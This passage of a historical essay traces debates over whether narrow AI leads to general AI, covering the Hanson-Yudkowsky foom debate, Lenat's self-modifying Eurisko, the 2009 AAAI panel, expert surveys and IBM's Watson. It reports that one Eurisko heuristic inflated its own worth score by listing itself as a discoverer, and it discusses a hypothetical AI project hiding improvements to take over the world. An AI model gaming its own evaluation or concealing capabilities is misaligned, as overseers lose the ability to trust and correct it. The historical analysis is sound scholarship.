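Ford's other argument was about demand. Wages are a cost to each employer, but they are also what most households spend. If automation cuts wages throughout the economy, firms may be able to produce more than people can afford to buy. Hanson had suggested that people could live on income from property and investments even if their labour earned very little. In *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (October 2009), Ford treated this as an extra assumption that Hanson needed in order to keep people consuming.

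Ford had identified a real gap. In Hanson's scenario, owners of land and of businesses that supply machines would grow rich. A small part of that wealth could support everyone, but only if people owned some of it or received a share. Most households own little apart from a home, and many don't own that. Lost wages alone don't make total demand collapse, though, because the money goes to someone else, who may spend or invest it.

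The two men were also forecasting different things. Hanson's scenario of explosive economic growth and collapsing wages begins when machines can do nearly every mental job about as well as people. Ford expected narrow AI to cause unemployment, so evidence about particular occupations could refute his forecast, but the failure of AGI to arrive would not.

### Many tools or a few insights

Narrow tools might also speed up AI research itself. In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, debated who would benefit if that happened. They wrote long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. According to LessWrong's *The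 Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they also discussed brain emulation and recursive self-improvement in general.

Hanson held that most gains in technology are small and come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. A tractor, for example, has thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement in one of them makes the tractor only slightly better. He expected AI to improve in the same way, with many firms making specialised tools, buying other firms' tools and adding to a growing stock of knowledge. To overtake everyone else, a single project would have to improve faster than the rest of the world combined while using mainly its own discoveries.

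A simple formula shows how far narrow tools could speed up research if people still had to do the remaining tasks at their old pace:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work that the tools take over)

Tools that did half the work could at most double the pace, and tools that did 90% could multiply it by up to ten. The remaining tasks would matter more and more, and they would probably be the ones least suited to narrow programs.

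In his post *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson asked readers to imagine a company whose tools help to improve one another, and which plans to keep the improvements secret until it can burst out and take over the world. He thought an investor should be very sceptical, because bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its own tools to build better ones. The tools were excellent, but the team never got far ahead of the rest of the computer industry, which took up its ideas.

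Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's process was not recursive enough. Better editing software helped Engelbart's engineers with a small part of their work but did not change their brains. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the system that finds the improvements.

He thought some insights make a whole range of problems easier. An AI that applied one to its own design would be better at finding the next. He compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where everything depended on whether each fission caused slightly more or slightly less than one further fission. If each improvement leads on average to *k* more, the total from a single improvement is:

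1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), when *k* is less than 1

With *k* at 0.5, the process produces two improvements and stops, and at 0.9 it produces ten. At 1 or above, the number of improvements has no limit. A self-improving program could therefore look disappointing for years and then improve very fast after a small change. The formula leaves out how long each improvement takes and whether improvements get harder to find, so it can't show that an AI's *k* would ever reach 1 or stay there.

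Yudkowsky's main evidence came from evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, but only humans build reactors. Humans did not evolve a separate faculty for each science. He inferred that a modest number of changes to brain design can produce very general abilities. Hanson answered that humans got ahead mainly because they could share what they learned, so each generation started with more knowledge than the last. Both accounts may be partly right, since some change in the brain probably made this sharing possible.

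Hanson also asked how many powerful design insights there were supposed to be. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective (2^20), and he doubted that even this would be enough for one project to overtake the world. From his own work in AI, he remembered researchers rearranging a few old architectural ideas in systems that contained almost no knowledge.

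Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about sharing between AI projects. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson argued that projects which exchanged parts and knowledge through common standards would beat projects that worked alone. Yudkowsky thought AIs of different designs would have trouble using one another's knowledge, whereas a successful AI could copy itself onto more machines. Cassimatis's difficulties connecting different methods give Yudkowsky's view some support. But programmers had shared code, data and algorithms for decades, and nearly all the narrow programs of 2008 depended on such sharing.

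A writer for the economics site Econlib later sided with Hanson about what would happen if superintelligence arrived, but was surprised that he found its arrival plausible. The debaters themselves agreed on much. Hanson expected machines to transform the economy within years of reaching human level, but he denied that one machine would do it alone from a basement.

If Hanson was right, AI advances through narrow tools, and we can learn something about progress by counting them. On Yudkowsky's view, these tools could multiply for decades without bringing anyone closer to the design that matters for general AI. He later wrote that deep learning systems had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson.

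### Eurisko, a program that changed its own rules

In 2008 both men could discuss Eurisko, a real program built to improve itself, which Doug Lenat began in 1976, some years before he started Cyc. Its predecessor, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if an operation has been useful many times, try a more general version". AM slowed down because it could not find new heuristics for the new concepts it produced, so Lenat decided to treat heuristics as another subject for a program to explore.

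In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes a failed attempt to generalise a heuristic called H12. Eurisko's records showed that H12 had often succeeded, which triggered another heuristic to try generalising it. A third heuristic changed "and" to "or" between the conditions in H12's test for when it might apply. The new version passed this test far more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Because such rules might be too sweeping, the program followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The rule against replacing "and" with "or" became permanent, as did a variant of another rule.

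So the program had learned, in a small way, how to make better changes to itself. It could also go wrong in unusual ways. Eurisko scored each heuristic for its worth, and H59's score quickly rose nearly to the maximum. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to put some code where the program couldn't alter it. Another new heuristic called for deleting all machine-made heuristics, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

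Eurisko's most famous success came in *Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The game's rules filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, including weapons, armour and types of damage. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and used the differences between winners and losers to write new design rules. It changed its designs at random at first, but the new rules soon guided the changes. This took about 1,300 hours of computing.

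Most competitors at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first exchange of fire of a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships and its opponent lost about five, leaving 81 against 15. After three more exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships and its opponent had one. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody on Lenat's side had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armour.

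Lenat went through Eurisko's results every morning, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. He also wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game rather than principles of naval design. Under one rule, for example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

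Some of what Eurisko learned survived the change of rules, which is a modest case of transfer from one version of a game to another. It had found that the best design was usually close to an extreme but not at it, and it used this heuristic to design a ship that mattered in the 1982 final.

Lenat also applied Eurisko to mathematics, programming, simulated evolution and the design of three-dimensional computer chips. It did well in chip design, where it found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. In mathematics, it produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics in about 500 hours of running, but no powerful heuristic specific to the subject. Eurisko could improve its heuristics, but when it altered the code that controlled its own operation, it always introduced a bug.

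Lenat's explanation was about representation, the form in which a program stores what it knows. AM stored mathematical concepts as short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, and a small random change to the code often gave another sensible concept. Heuristics in Lisp were much longer, some with conditions over a page long, and a small change nearly always made them useless. Lenat and the program gradually divided the heuristics into many labelled slots, which shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Small changes then produced useful heuristics. But new subjects kept requiring new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics.

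*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983) took the explanation further. If the programs succeeded because Lisp happened to suit mathematics, some of the intelligence seemed to belong to the language and to the people who had chosen it. Lenat and Brown asked where the meaning of such discoveries "really resides" and concluded that representation has a crucial and unique role in forming theories. Their point resembles Voss's complaint that people select and format the data for narrow programs, but Lenat was writing about programs he had built.

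In 1983 Lenat still reported growing success and planned more work on chips, but he soon turned to Cyc. Haase recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. Other researchers could not easily examine Eurisko because Lenat kept its code private. Enthusiasts found the code in a public archive after his death, and according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, one of them ran it with almost no changes.

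Yudkowsky concluded that access to one's own rules isn't enough. He admired Eurisko as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but its improvements had not led to enough further improvements, so its *k*, in the notation above, was below 1. He thought it lacked the abstract insight that lets people search efficiently. He also thought Lenat had wasted his later career on Cyc.

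Hanson defended Cyc. As he understood it, Lenat had learned from Eurisko that architecture is overrated and that programs learn slowly because they know so little. So it made sense to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and ask questions for itself.

The 1983 papers don't quite support either man. Lenat wrote that a suitable representation was even more necessary than new heuristics, which makes design matter more than Hanson allowed. But the representation had to fit each subject, and improving it was slow, cumulative work, which is closer to Hanson's view than to the idea of progress through a few deep insights. Eurisko shows that a program can improve itself without general intelligence or runaway improvement. But it was a single program running on the very slow computers of the early 1980s, so it can't show what a stronger program would do.

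### What the AAAI panel thought deserved attention

While Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating, mainstream researchers were discussing some of the same questions. Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, set up a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, none of them a founder of the AGI community. The members included Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, along with Alan Mackworth, who had praised the field's comprehensive toolbox in 2005, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built Stanley.

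After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes, after recently halting some of their own experiments. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed that AI was in a very different position. Its progress had been steady, and its researchers often found the pace disappointing.

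One subgroup considered an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was sceptical overall about this, about Kurzweil's singularity and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely its different forms were. The subgroup also proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman did not give those reasons in their interim report, so readers cannot check the panel's argument, and its scepticism is evidence of little beyond expert opinion in 2009.

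The panel was much more specific about systems that existed or seemed close. It was concerned, for example, that criminals or hostile governments might use AI in computer viruses that learned about their victims over a long period and then acted in secret. The members knew of no such attacks yet, but wanted researchers to prepare defences. They also recommended work on privacy, on programs that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on handing control smoothly between a machine and a person.

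Another subgroup dealt with law and ethics. Its members asked who is liable when a program that recommends medical treatment or selects targets for weapons makes a serious mistake. They also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings. All of these problems can arise with narrow AI. A virus doesn't need general intelligence to study its victim's email, and a diagnostic program limited to one field can still harm a patient. The narrowness may add to the danger, since such a program can't detect that a case lies outside its competence unless its builders have provided for that.

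The interim report does not mention jobs or wages, although Hanson's article had come out a year earlier and Ford's book appeared the same year. The panel was asked few economic questions. The remit AAAI published covered public anxieties about disruptive futures, guidelines for research, and policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave.

Six members presented the panel's work at a conference in Pasadena in July 2009, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that study's origins to the panel. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that in 2009 the members had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to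 work.

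## What surveys of the AGI community found, 2006 to 2013

Selman's account of how opinion shifted between 2009 and 2014 is one man's impression. Several people tried to measure such opinions in these years, mostly with questionnaires handed out at conferences. They mainly asked when human-level AI would arrive, so evidence on whether narrow AI leads to it comes from answers to other questions and from respondents' comments.

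### The AGI-09 survey

The most detailed poll of AGI researchers took place at AGI-09, the community's conference in Washington, in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the 21 participants. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Six led research at independent AI or information technology organisations, and two were researchers at major corporations. The others were a non-profit administrator and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

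*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) adapted its questionnaire from earlier studies of expert judgement, in particular one about the effect of aerosols on the climate. Every participant answered a standard set of questions and then some individual ones. For each milestone, participants gave a best estimate and the years by which they thought it 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% likely. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* treats the best estimate as the 50% point, though one participant seems to have meant something else by it.

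The four milestones were passing a third-grade exam (for children of about nine), passing the Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science and going beyond human level. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) gives the median answers for three of them.

| Milestone | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade exam | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
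| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

With only 21 answers, a few different participants could have changed the median. There was also a good deal of disagreement that the medians don't show. Most participants were optimistic and a few were not, though even the most pessimistic gave some milestones at least a 10% chance within a few decades. Participants agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as the other three milestones, but disagreed on the order of those three.

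Some participants asked what kind of Turing test the question meant. The organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation rather than five minutes, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass the shorter test. The organisers were evidently worried about narrow programs, but AI Impacts points out that they still seem to have had ordinary social conversation in mind. An examiner could also use the hour to test almost any mental ability, and participants who pictured that were estimating when AI would pass a much harder test.

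Participants also said how their dates would change if governments or companies spent $100 billion a year on AGI research. Because of a typing error, the question sometimes gave the sum as $1 billion. The dates moved by only a few years, but this is hard to interpret because some of the answers were about the smaller sum.

The comments are clearer. Many participants thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, which money would not buy. Several expected huge budgets to slow research because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Some mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded failure. They preferred modest grants to many groups with different approaches. Goertzel and his co-authors thought these doubts were very likely sincere, since the doubters stood to gain most from the money. This is fair, but many of them also feared that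 funders would choose badly, and researchers whose approach the mainstream had ignored had some reason to expect the money to go to others.

### Narrow systems in the AGI-09 answers

AI Impacts lists the questionnaire's subjects as the milestones, funding, whether the first AGI would have a body, which software approach it would use, the risk of a bad outcome, quantum computing, and whether a copied brain would be conscious. The list does not include whether narrow AI leads to AGI.

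The dates respondents predicted for general AI don't show whether they expected narrow AI to lead to it. Someone who, like Kurzweil, expected narrow programs to merge into general AI quickly might answer 2030, and so might someone who, like Voss, thought narrow AI was a dead end but that a direct attempt would succeed.

The question about software was closer to the debate over narrow AI. Participants could choose a single technique, such as evolutionary learning, neural networks, probability theory or a large store of hand-entered knowledge, or an integrative design that combined several. A strong majority favoured integrative designs, which Goertzel had argued for on the grounds of cognitive synergy. Probability theory was the most popular single technique, but none had strong support from more than a few people.

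This result suggests that people at AGI-09 tended to doubt that one improved technique would be enough. It provides little evidence of what they thought about existing narrow programs, because both Brachman, who wanted to connect parts that specialists had already developed, and Goertzel, who expected to redesign most of them, would have ticked "integrative design". Müller and Bostrom (2016) add in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the survey was not anonymous and that its response rate is unknown. One of the people asking the questions was leading an integrative project, which may have influenced some answers, though there is no way to know how many.

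One expert thought the third-grade exam might be the first milestone reached, because advances in language processing could be enough to pass it "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Deep Blue had similarly won at chess without general intelligence. The expert was a member of the AGI community, and the organisers had chosen the exam as a sign of progress towards AGI. If the expert was right, the early median date for the exam is partly a forecast about narrow AI.

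Other experts expected AI to produce Nobel-quality science before it passed the Turing test. They argued that a machine passing for human would have to fake human weaknesses and might have to hide its superior abilities. One remarked that people get bored, lose track of the task and think about sex, none of which helps with research. These experts were imagining a general system that did science without imitating people. They left out the possibility that a narrow program could contribute to one piece of prize-winning work, as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, later did.

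Only one of the comments that Goertzel and his co-authors published describes a gradual route from existing software to AGI. This participant wrote that "AGIs will be built upon tools that have been developed from previous tools", and that the tools would need time to mature even in a crash programme. Hanson had said much the same to Yudkowsky a few months earlier. Another participant expected computers to do nearly all trained intellectual work within thirty years, for pennies an hour, and thought AGI would probably eliminate almost all well-paid jobs. Ford's book, published the same year, predicted severe job losses without AGI.

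### AI@50 and Klein's online poll

In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the summer project there that launched the field. The audience voted on questions with wireless handsets. Goertzel and his co-authors describe a poll of seven questions, but Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the results from the organisers, count 39 over three days. One asked for the earliest date by which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence:

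| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Goertzel and his co-authors wrote that their results broadly agreed with this poll, because both suggested that significant numbers of informed people expected AGI by about the middle of the century. But the two polls support different conclusions. Only 23 of the 123 voters at Dartmouth expected AGI within fifty years, and 50 said it would never happen.

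Part of the difference may come from the wording. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, suggested that some voters took "every aspect" to include consciousness, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. This fits another vote from the same day, in which only 15 of 110 voters (14%) said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Many people at Dartmouth apparently thought a machine could simulate human thought but not every aspect of human intelligence.

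Muehlhauser also thought many of the voters were probably students. The audience included the surviving participants of the 1956 project and many prominent researchers, but also a group of graduate students paid for by DARPA, and Dartmouth College (2006) had invited 25 young postdoctoral researchers. The votes came mostly from people outside the AGI community, whom the other polls of the period had trouble reaching, but they don't represent senior AI experts alone.

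In August 2007, Bruce Klein ran an online survey with one question, which asked when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. He worked at Novamente, Goertzel's company, and at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). He got 888 answers, about half of which gave dates before 2050. *Klein AGI Survey*, by AI Impacts, identifies the respondents only as "friends" of some unspecified kind, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe them as mostly AI optimists.

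A large sample like Klein's limits random error, but it does not remove bias in who responds. If he had drawn 888 people at random from some population, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 21 points for a sample of 21. But if optimists are more likely to know Klein or to answer him, collecting more answers will not correct the result.

### The Oxford poll of 2011 and its question about Watson

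The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, ran a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who both worked at the institute, collected 35 anonymous survey forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance of such a machine, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Two respondents thought it impossible.

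The poll asked respondents how likely IBM's Watson computer was to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against its best human champions a month later. The median answer was 64.5%, and answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Philosophers were the most doubtful, with a median of 50%, but the differences between professions were not statistically significant. Watson won, but a single win can't show that 64.5% was too low.

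The Watson question was about the result, not what a win would mean for general AI. Sandberg and Bostrom checked all the answers for correlations and found three significant ones, none involving Watson. So they found no sign that people confident in this narrow system expected human-level AI sooner. With so few forms, though, only a strong correlation would have been statistically significant.

Their question about milestones, which asked for any achievement after which respondents would expect human-level AI within five years, gives better evidence of how they regarded narrow success. Nine of the 24 answers mention copying an animal's brain or matching its intelligence, from mouse to ape, and others mention a toddler or a child of seven or eight. Only one answer, winning a formal debate, names the kind of contest IBM entered. One respondent would be convinced if an AI had written the world's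 best chess program. That would test the program's builder, and Goertzel thought the builder did the generalising. Another wrote "abstract skills transfer". Respondents had largely given up expecting a narrow program's victory to be a sign that general AI was near, at least as a milestone they could name in advance.

Respondents at the conference also answered a question about what kind of organisation would develop human-level AI first. The most common choices were industry, academia and the military, but one suggestion under "other" was that a narrow AI project might produce human-level AI by accident. The report gives no probability for this happening.

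Of 32 respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, eight expected the first human-level AI to be extremely close to biology, twelve expected it to be substantially inspired by the brain, and twelve expected it to be completely artificial. The survey did not offer integrative designs as an option, although they had been much more popular than the alternatives at AGI-09.

### Four groups and one questionnaire

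Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, which allows AGI researchers to be compared with others. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They avoided the terms "AGI" and "human-level" because they thought these would provoke resistance or suggest a particular camp. A large collection of narrow programs could in principle satisfy this definition, which is close to Nilsson's employment test.

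| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI group's 50% date was eight to ten years earlier than the others', a smaller gap than the community's disagreement with mainstream AI might suggest. The groups differed far more about what would happen next. The AGI group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within thirty years of reaching this level, while the most cited authors gave 50%.

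They also disagreed about brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI group but none of the most cited authors picked as an approach that might contribute most. The groups' choices of approach did not otherwise differ significantly. Respondents could pick as many approaches as they liked, and across all four groups 48% picked cognitive science, 42% integrated cognitive architectures and 40% neural networks. By this measure, integration did not stand out, even among AGI researchers.

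### How the choice of respondents shaped the answers

Müller and Bostrom's median for all 170 replies was 2040, the same as for the AGI group alone. That group had the highest response rate and supplied 72 of the replies. As *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out, most AI research at the time concerned specialised tasks, so AGI researchers had far more weight in the poll than in the field.

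Low response rates make these results uncertain. Half of the 29 cited authors who replied, about 15 people, gave 2050 or earlier as their 50% date. The share among all 100 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 71 agreed with them, to 86%, if all of them did. The same calculation for the AGI conferences gives a range of 32% to 68% for 2040.

Some people chose not to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer such a "biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the question, and people as hostile as Dreyfus were the least likely to respond when pressed. The published medians also leave out everyone who answered "never", which 28 of the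 170 respondents did for the 90% date.

A survey at an AGI conference would overrepresent optimists even if everyone there replied. A person who thinks general AI is two centuries away is unlikely to spend a career on it, and people tend to be hopeful about their own projects. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half of the 60 respondents at that conference expected AGI before 2030. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, also by AI Impacts, compared published predictions as well as surveys and found that people working in AGI were about two decades more optimistic at the median. They had also thought more about the subject than most, so some of the gap could reflect knowledge.

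*Superintelligence reading group 2 forecasting AI*, a post for an online reading group, argues that we can treat the survey answers as an upper limit because we know which way selection biases them. If these experts give AGI a 10% chance by 2022, the true chance is probably no higher. This is a sensible way to handle selection bias, but it fails if the experts share another mistake that pushes their answers the other way, such as too little faith in a method that few of them were working on.

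From about 2012, Robin Hanson informally asked around ten experts in narrow fields of AI how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years, rather than asking them for forecasts. About half the answers were between 5% and 10%, and only one of the six who commented on the pace thought it was speeding up. AI Impacts notes in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) that at 10% every twenty years, the whole distance would take 200 years.

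Hanson asked about narrow progress more directly than the other polls did, and the specialists answered from what they had seen. But he had only ten conversations, and the straight-line projection assumes that a method developed in one subfield will never suddenly help the others. It also estimates when AI will reach human-level ability in separate fields, and those abilities might not add up to a general system. A larger 2016 survey with similar questions did not appear to find such long timelines, though AI Impacts had not analysed those answers carefully.

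Expert surveys as of 2026 are far larger, but their predicted dates are still unstable. In a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 1,714 people answered the question about human-level AI. Their median date for a 50% chance of it was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

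## Watson, Atari and AlphaZero as evidence, 2011 to 2018

IBM and the London company DeepMind built systems that gave both sides of the debate new evidence. IBM's Watson won a television quiz in 2011. A DeepMind program had learned dozens of Atari video games by 2015, and the company's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017. Later systems have surpassed all three, but each tested a claim made about narrow AI before 2011.

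### How Watson chose an answer

In the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, three contestants hear clues on almost any subject and race to press a buzzer. A right answer earns the value of the clue and a wrong one costs the same amount, so a contestant has to judge within seconds how likely an answer is to be right. If that probability is *p*, and we ignore what the opponents might do, answering a $1,000 clue is worth on average:

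*p* × $1,000 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000

This comes to nothing at 50% and to $700 at 85%.

IBM already had a question-answering program, which four people had developed over six years. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that after a month of adaptation, the program answered 13% of a sample of clues correctly. The team then spent many months adding algorithms from the research literature, with little effect, because published results were hard to carry over to another system. They eventually replaced nearly everything, including the basic design. Pennachin and Goertzel had warned that parts built in isolation contribute less to a larger system than people expect, and IBM had this problem even though its system only answered questions.

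The new design first looked for the word in the clue that shows what kind of answer is needed, such as "country" or "maneuver". It then searched a large stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literature, without access to the web, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. Quick tests then cut the list to roughly 100.

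Watson then searched again for passages containing both a candidate answer and the words of the clue, and more than 50 programs scored this evidence. Suppose the clue is about someone who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and Watson finds a sentence stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counts matching words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that compares the grammar identifies Nixon as the person pardoned. Another program, which checks dates, ruled out Thoreau as the man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, because Thoreau was born in 1817.

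Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, and combined all the scores into one confidence figure. A learning algorithm had worked out how much weight to give each score from past questions with known answers, using separate models for different types of question. If the confidence was high enough, Watson pressed the buzzer. All this took two hours per clue on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds.

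In 2010, Watson was right about 85% of the time when it attempted 70% of the clues. Winning contestants typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and were right on 85% to 95% of those. According to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, the match was played at IBM's laboratory on 14 January 2011 and aired a month later. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound. Ferrucci and his team had also pointed out in advance that one match is a small sample. Their blind tests on more than 2,000 clues are better evidence of what Watson could do.

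### What AGI researchers made of Watson

Jones reports in *Jeopardy-Playing Watson Computer System Could Revolutionize Research* that Oren Etzioni, who also worked on question answering, ranked Watson's *Jeopardy!* contest alongside Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. Kurzweil went further, writing that only humans had been able to understand the nested structures of language and build ideas out of other ideas, and that Watson was a stunning example of computers starting to do so.

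Goertzel (2011), in *Watson*, would not go nearly that far. He said he felt excited and even proud watching the match, but described Watson as much closer to a supercharged search engine than to a "prototype robot overlord". In his view, it matched the text of questions against many possible answers, whereas human intelligence also includes abstraction without language, habit learning, sensory imagination and creativity, all working together. He still expected Watson's underlying technologies to play some part when AGI arrived.

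Watson compared grammar, dates and places, so "matching text" understates what it did. But Goertzel was right about its range, since Watson could only find answers that somebody had already written down in some form. Wang leaves Watson and AlphaGo off his list of AGI projects because neither was clearly aimed at AGI. He also objects to showing intelligence by solving some hard practical problem. He argues that no problem defines intelligence, and that a special-purpose solution lacks generality and flexibility.

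Watson's design is more favourable to Brachman, who wanted researchers to connect the parts they had. Its builders combined over 100 techniques without forcing them to share one scheme of categories. In 2008 they tried the system on a different set of questions, from a US government-backed research competition, and it got about 35% right. After they added a few components made for those questions and retrained the ranking, it got more than 60%, beating older programs built for that competition. People did much of the generalising by choosing the components, but this took them weeks rather than years.

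Watson's development also bears on cognitive synergy, Goertzel's claim that a partly complete mind shows little of its final ability. Watson, by contrast, improved in small, fairly steady steps, no single algorithm dominated, and the effects of different algorithms overlapped. Goertzel could fairly reply that his claim is about minds, not quiz players, but in that case Watson is also not evidence that a mind could be assembled in the same way.

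### From quiz questions to cancer

IBM soon turned to medicine. In IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*, Mark Kris, an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, looked forward to having Watson fully trained and ready to assist the hospital's doctors in late 2013.

*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American, examines the resulting product, Watson for Oncology, three years after IBM began selling it. After nearly six years of work, the system covered seven types of cancer. It searched the medical literature for background, but its recommendations came entirely from training by about two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. It did not learn from whether patients lived or died. Voss judges a system by whose intelligence solves the problem, and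 by that standard most of the intelligence was the doctors'.

The quiz had suited Watson in ways that medicine didn't. Every clue has an accepted answer, and IBM had thousands of old clues to train on. At one training session the reporters attended, three specialists had to decide, with hardly any evidence, what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Reading is also different in medicine. In an interview that BigDATAwire (2021) quotes, Kris said that the information that leads doctors to change their care may not be a study's main point.

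Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology. Its agreement with doctors ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%, and was generally lower for advanced disease, older patients and hospitals without access to the recommended treatments. Most of the simpler systems in the review, which followed published guidelines through a decision tree, agreed with doctors more than 80% of the time. This comparison is rough because the patients differed from study to study, and agreement with doctors doesn't show that a recommendation was right.

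A separate project at MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, cost more than $60 million before the hospital shelved it, although allegations of mismanagement make it hard to know how much to blame on the technology. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business. The deal did not include the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). Watson had moved from one set of factual questions to another in a few weeks, but years of work did not make it a good general adviser on cancer.

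### Hayes on the success of shortcuts

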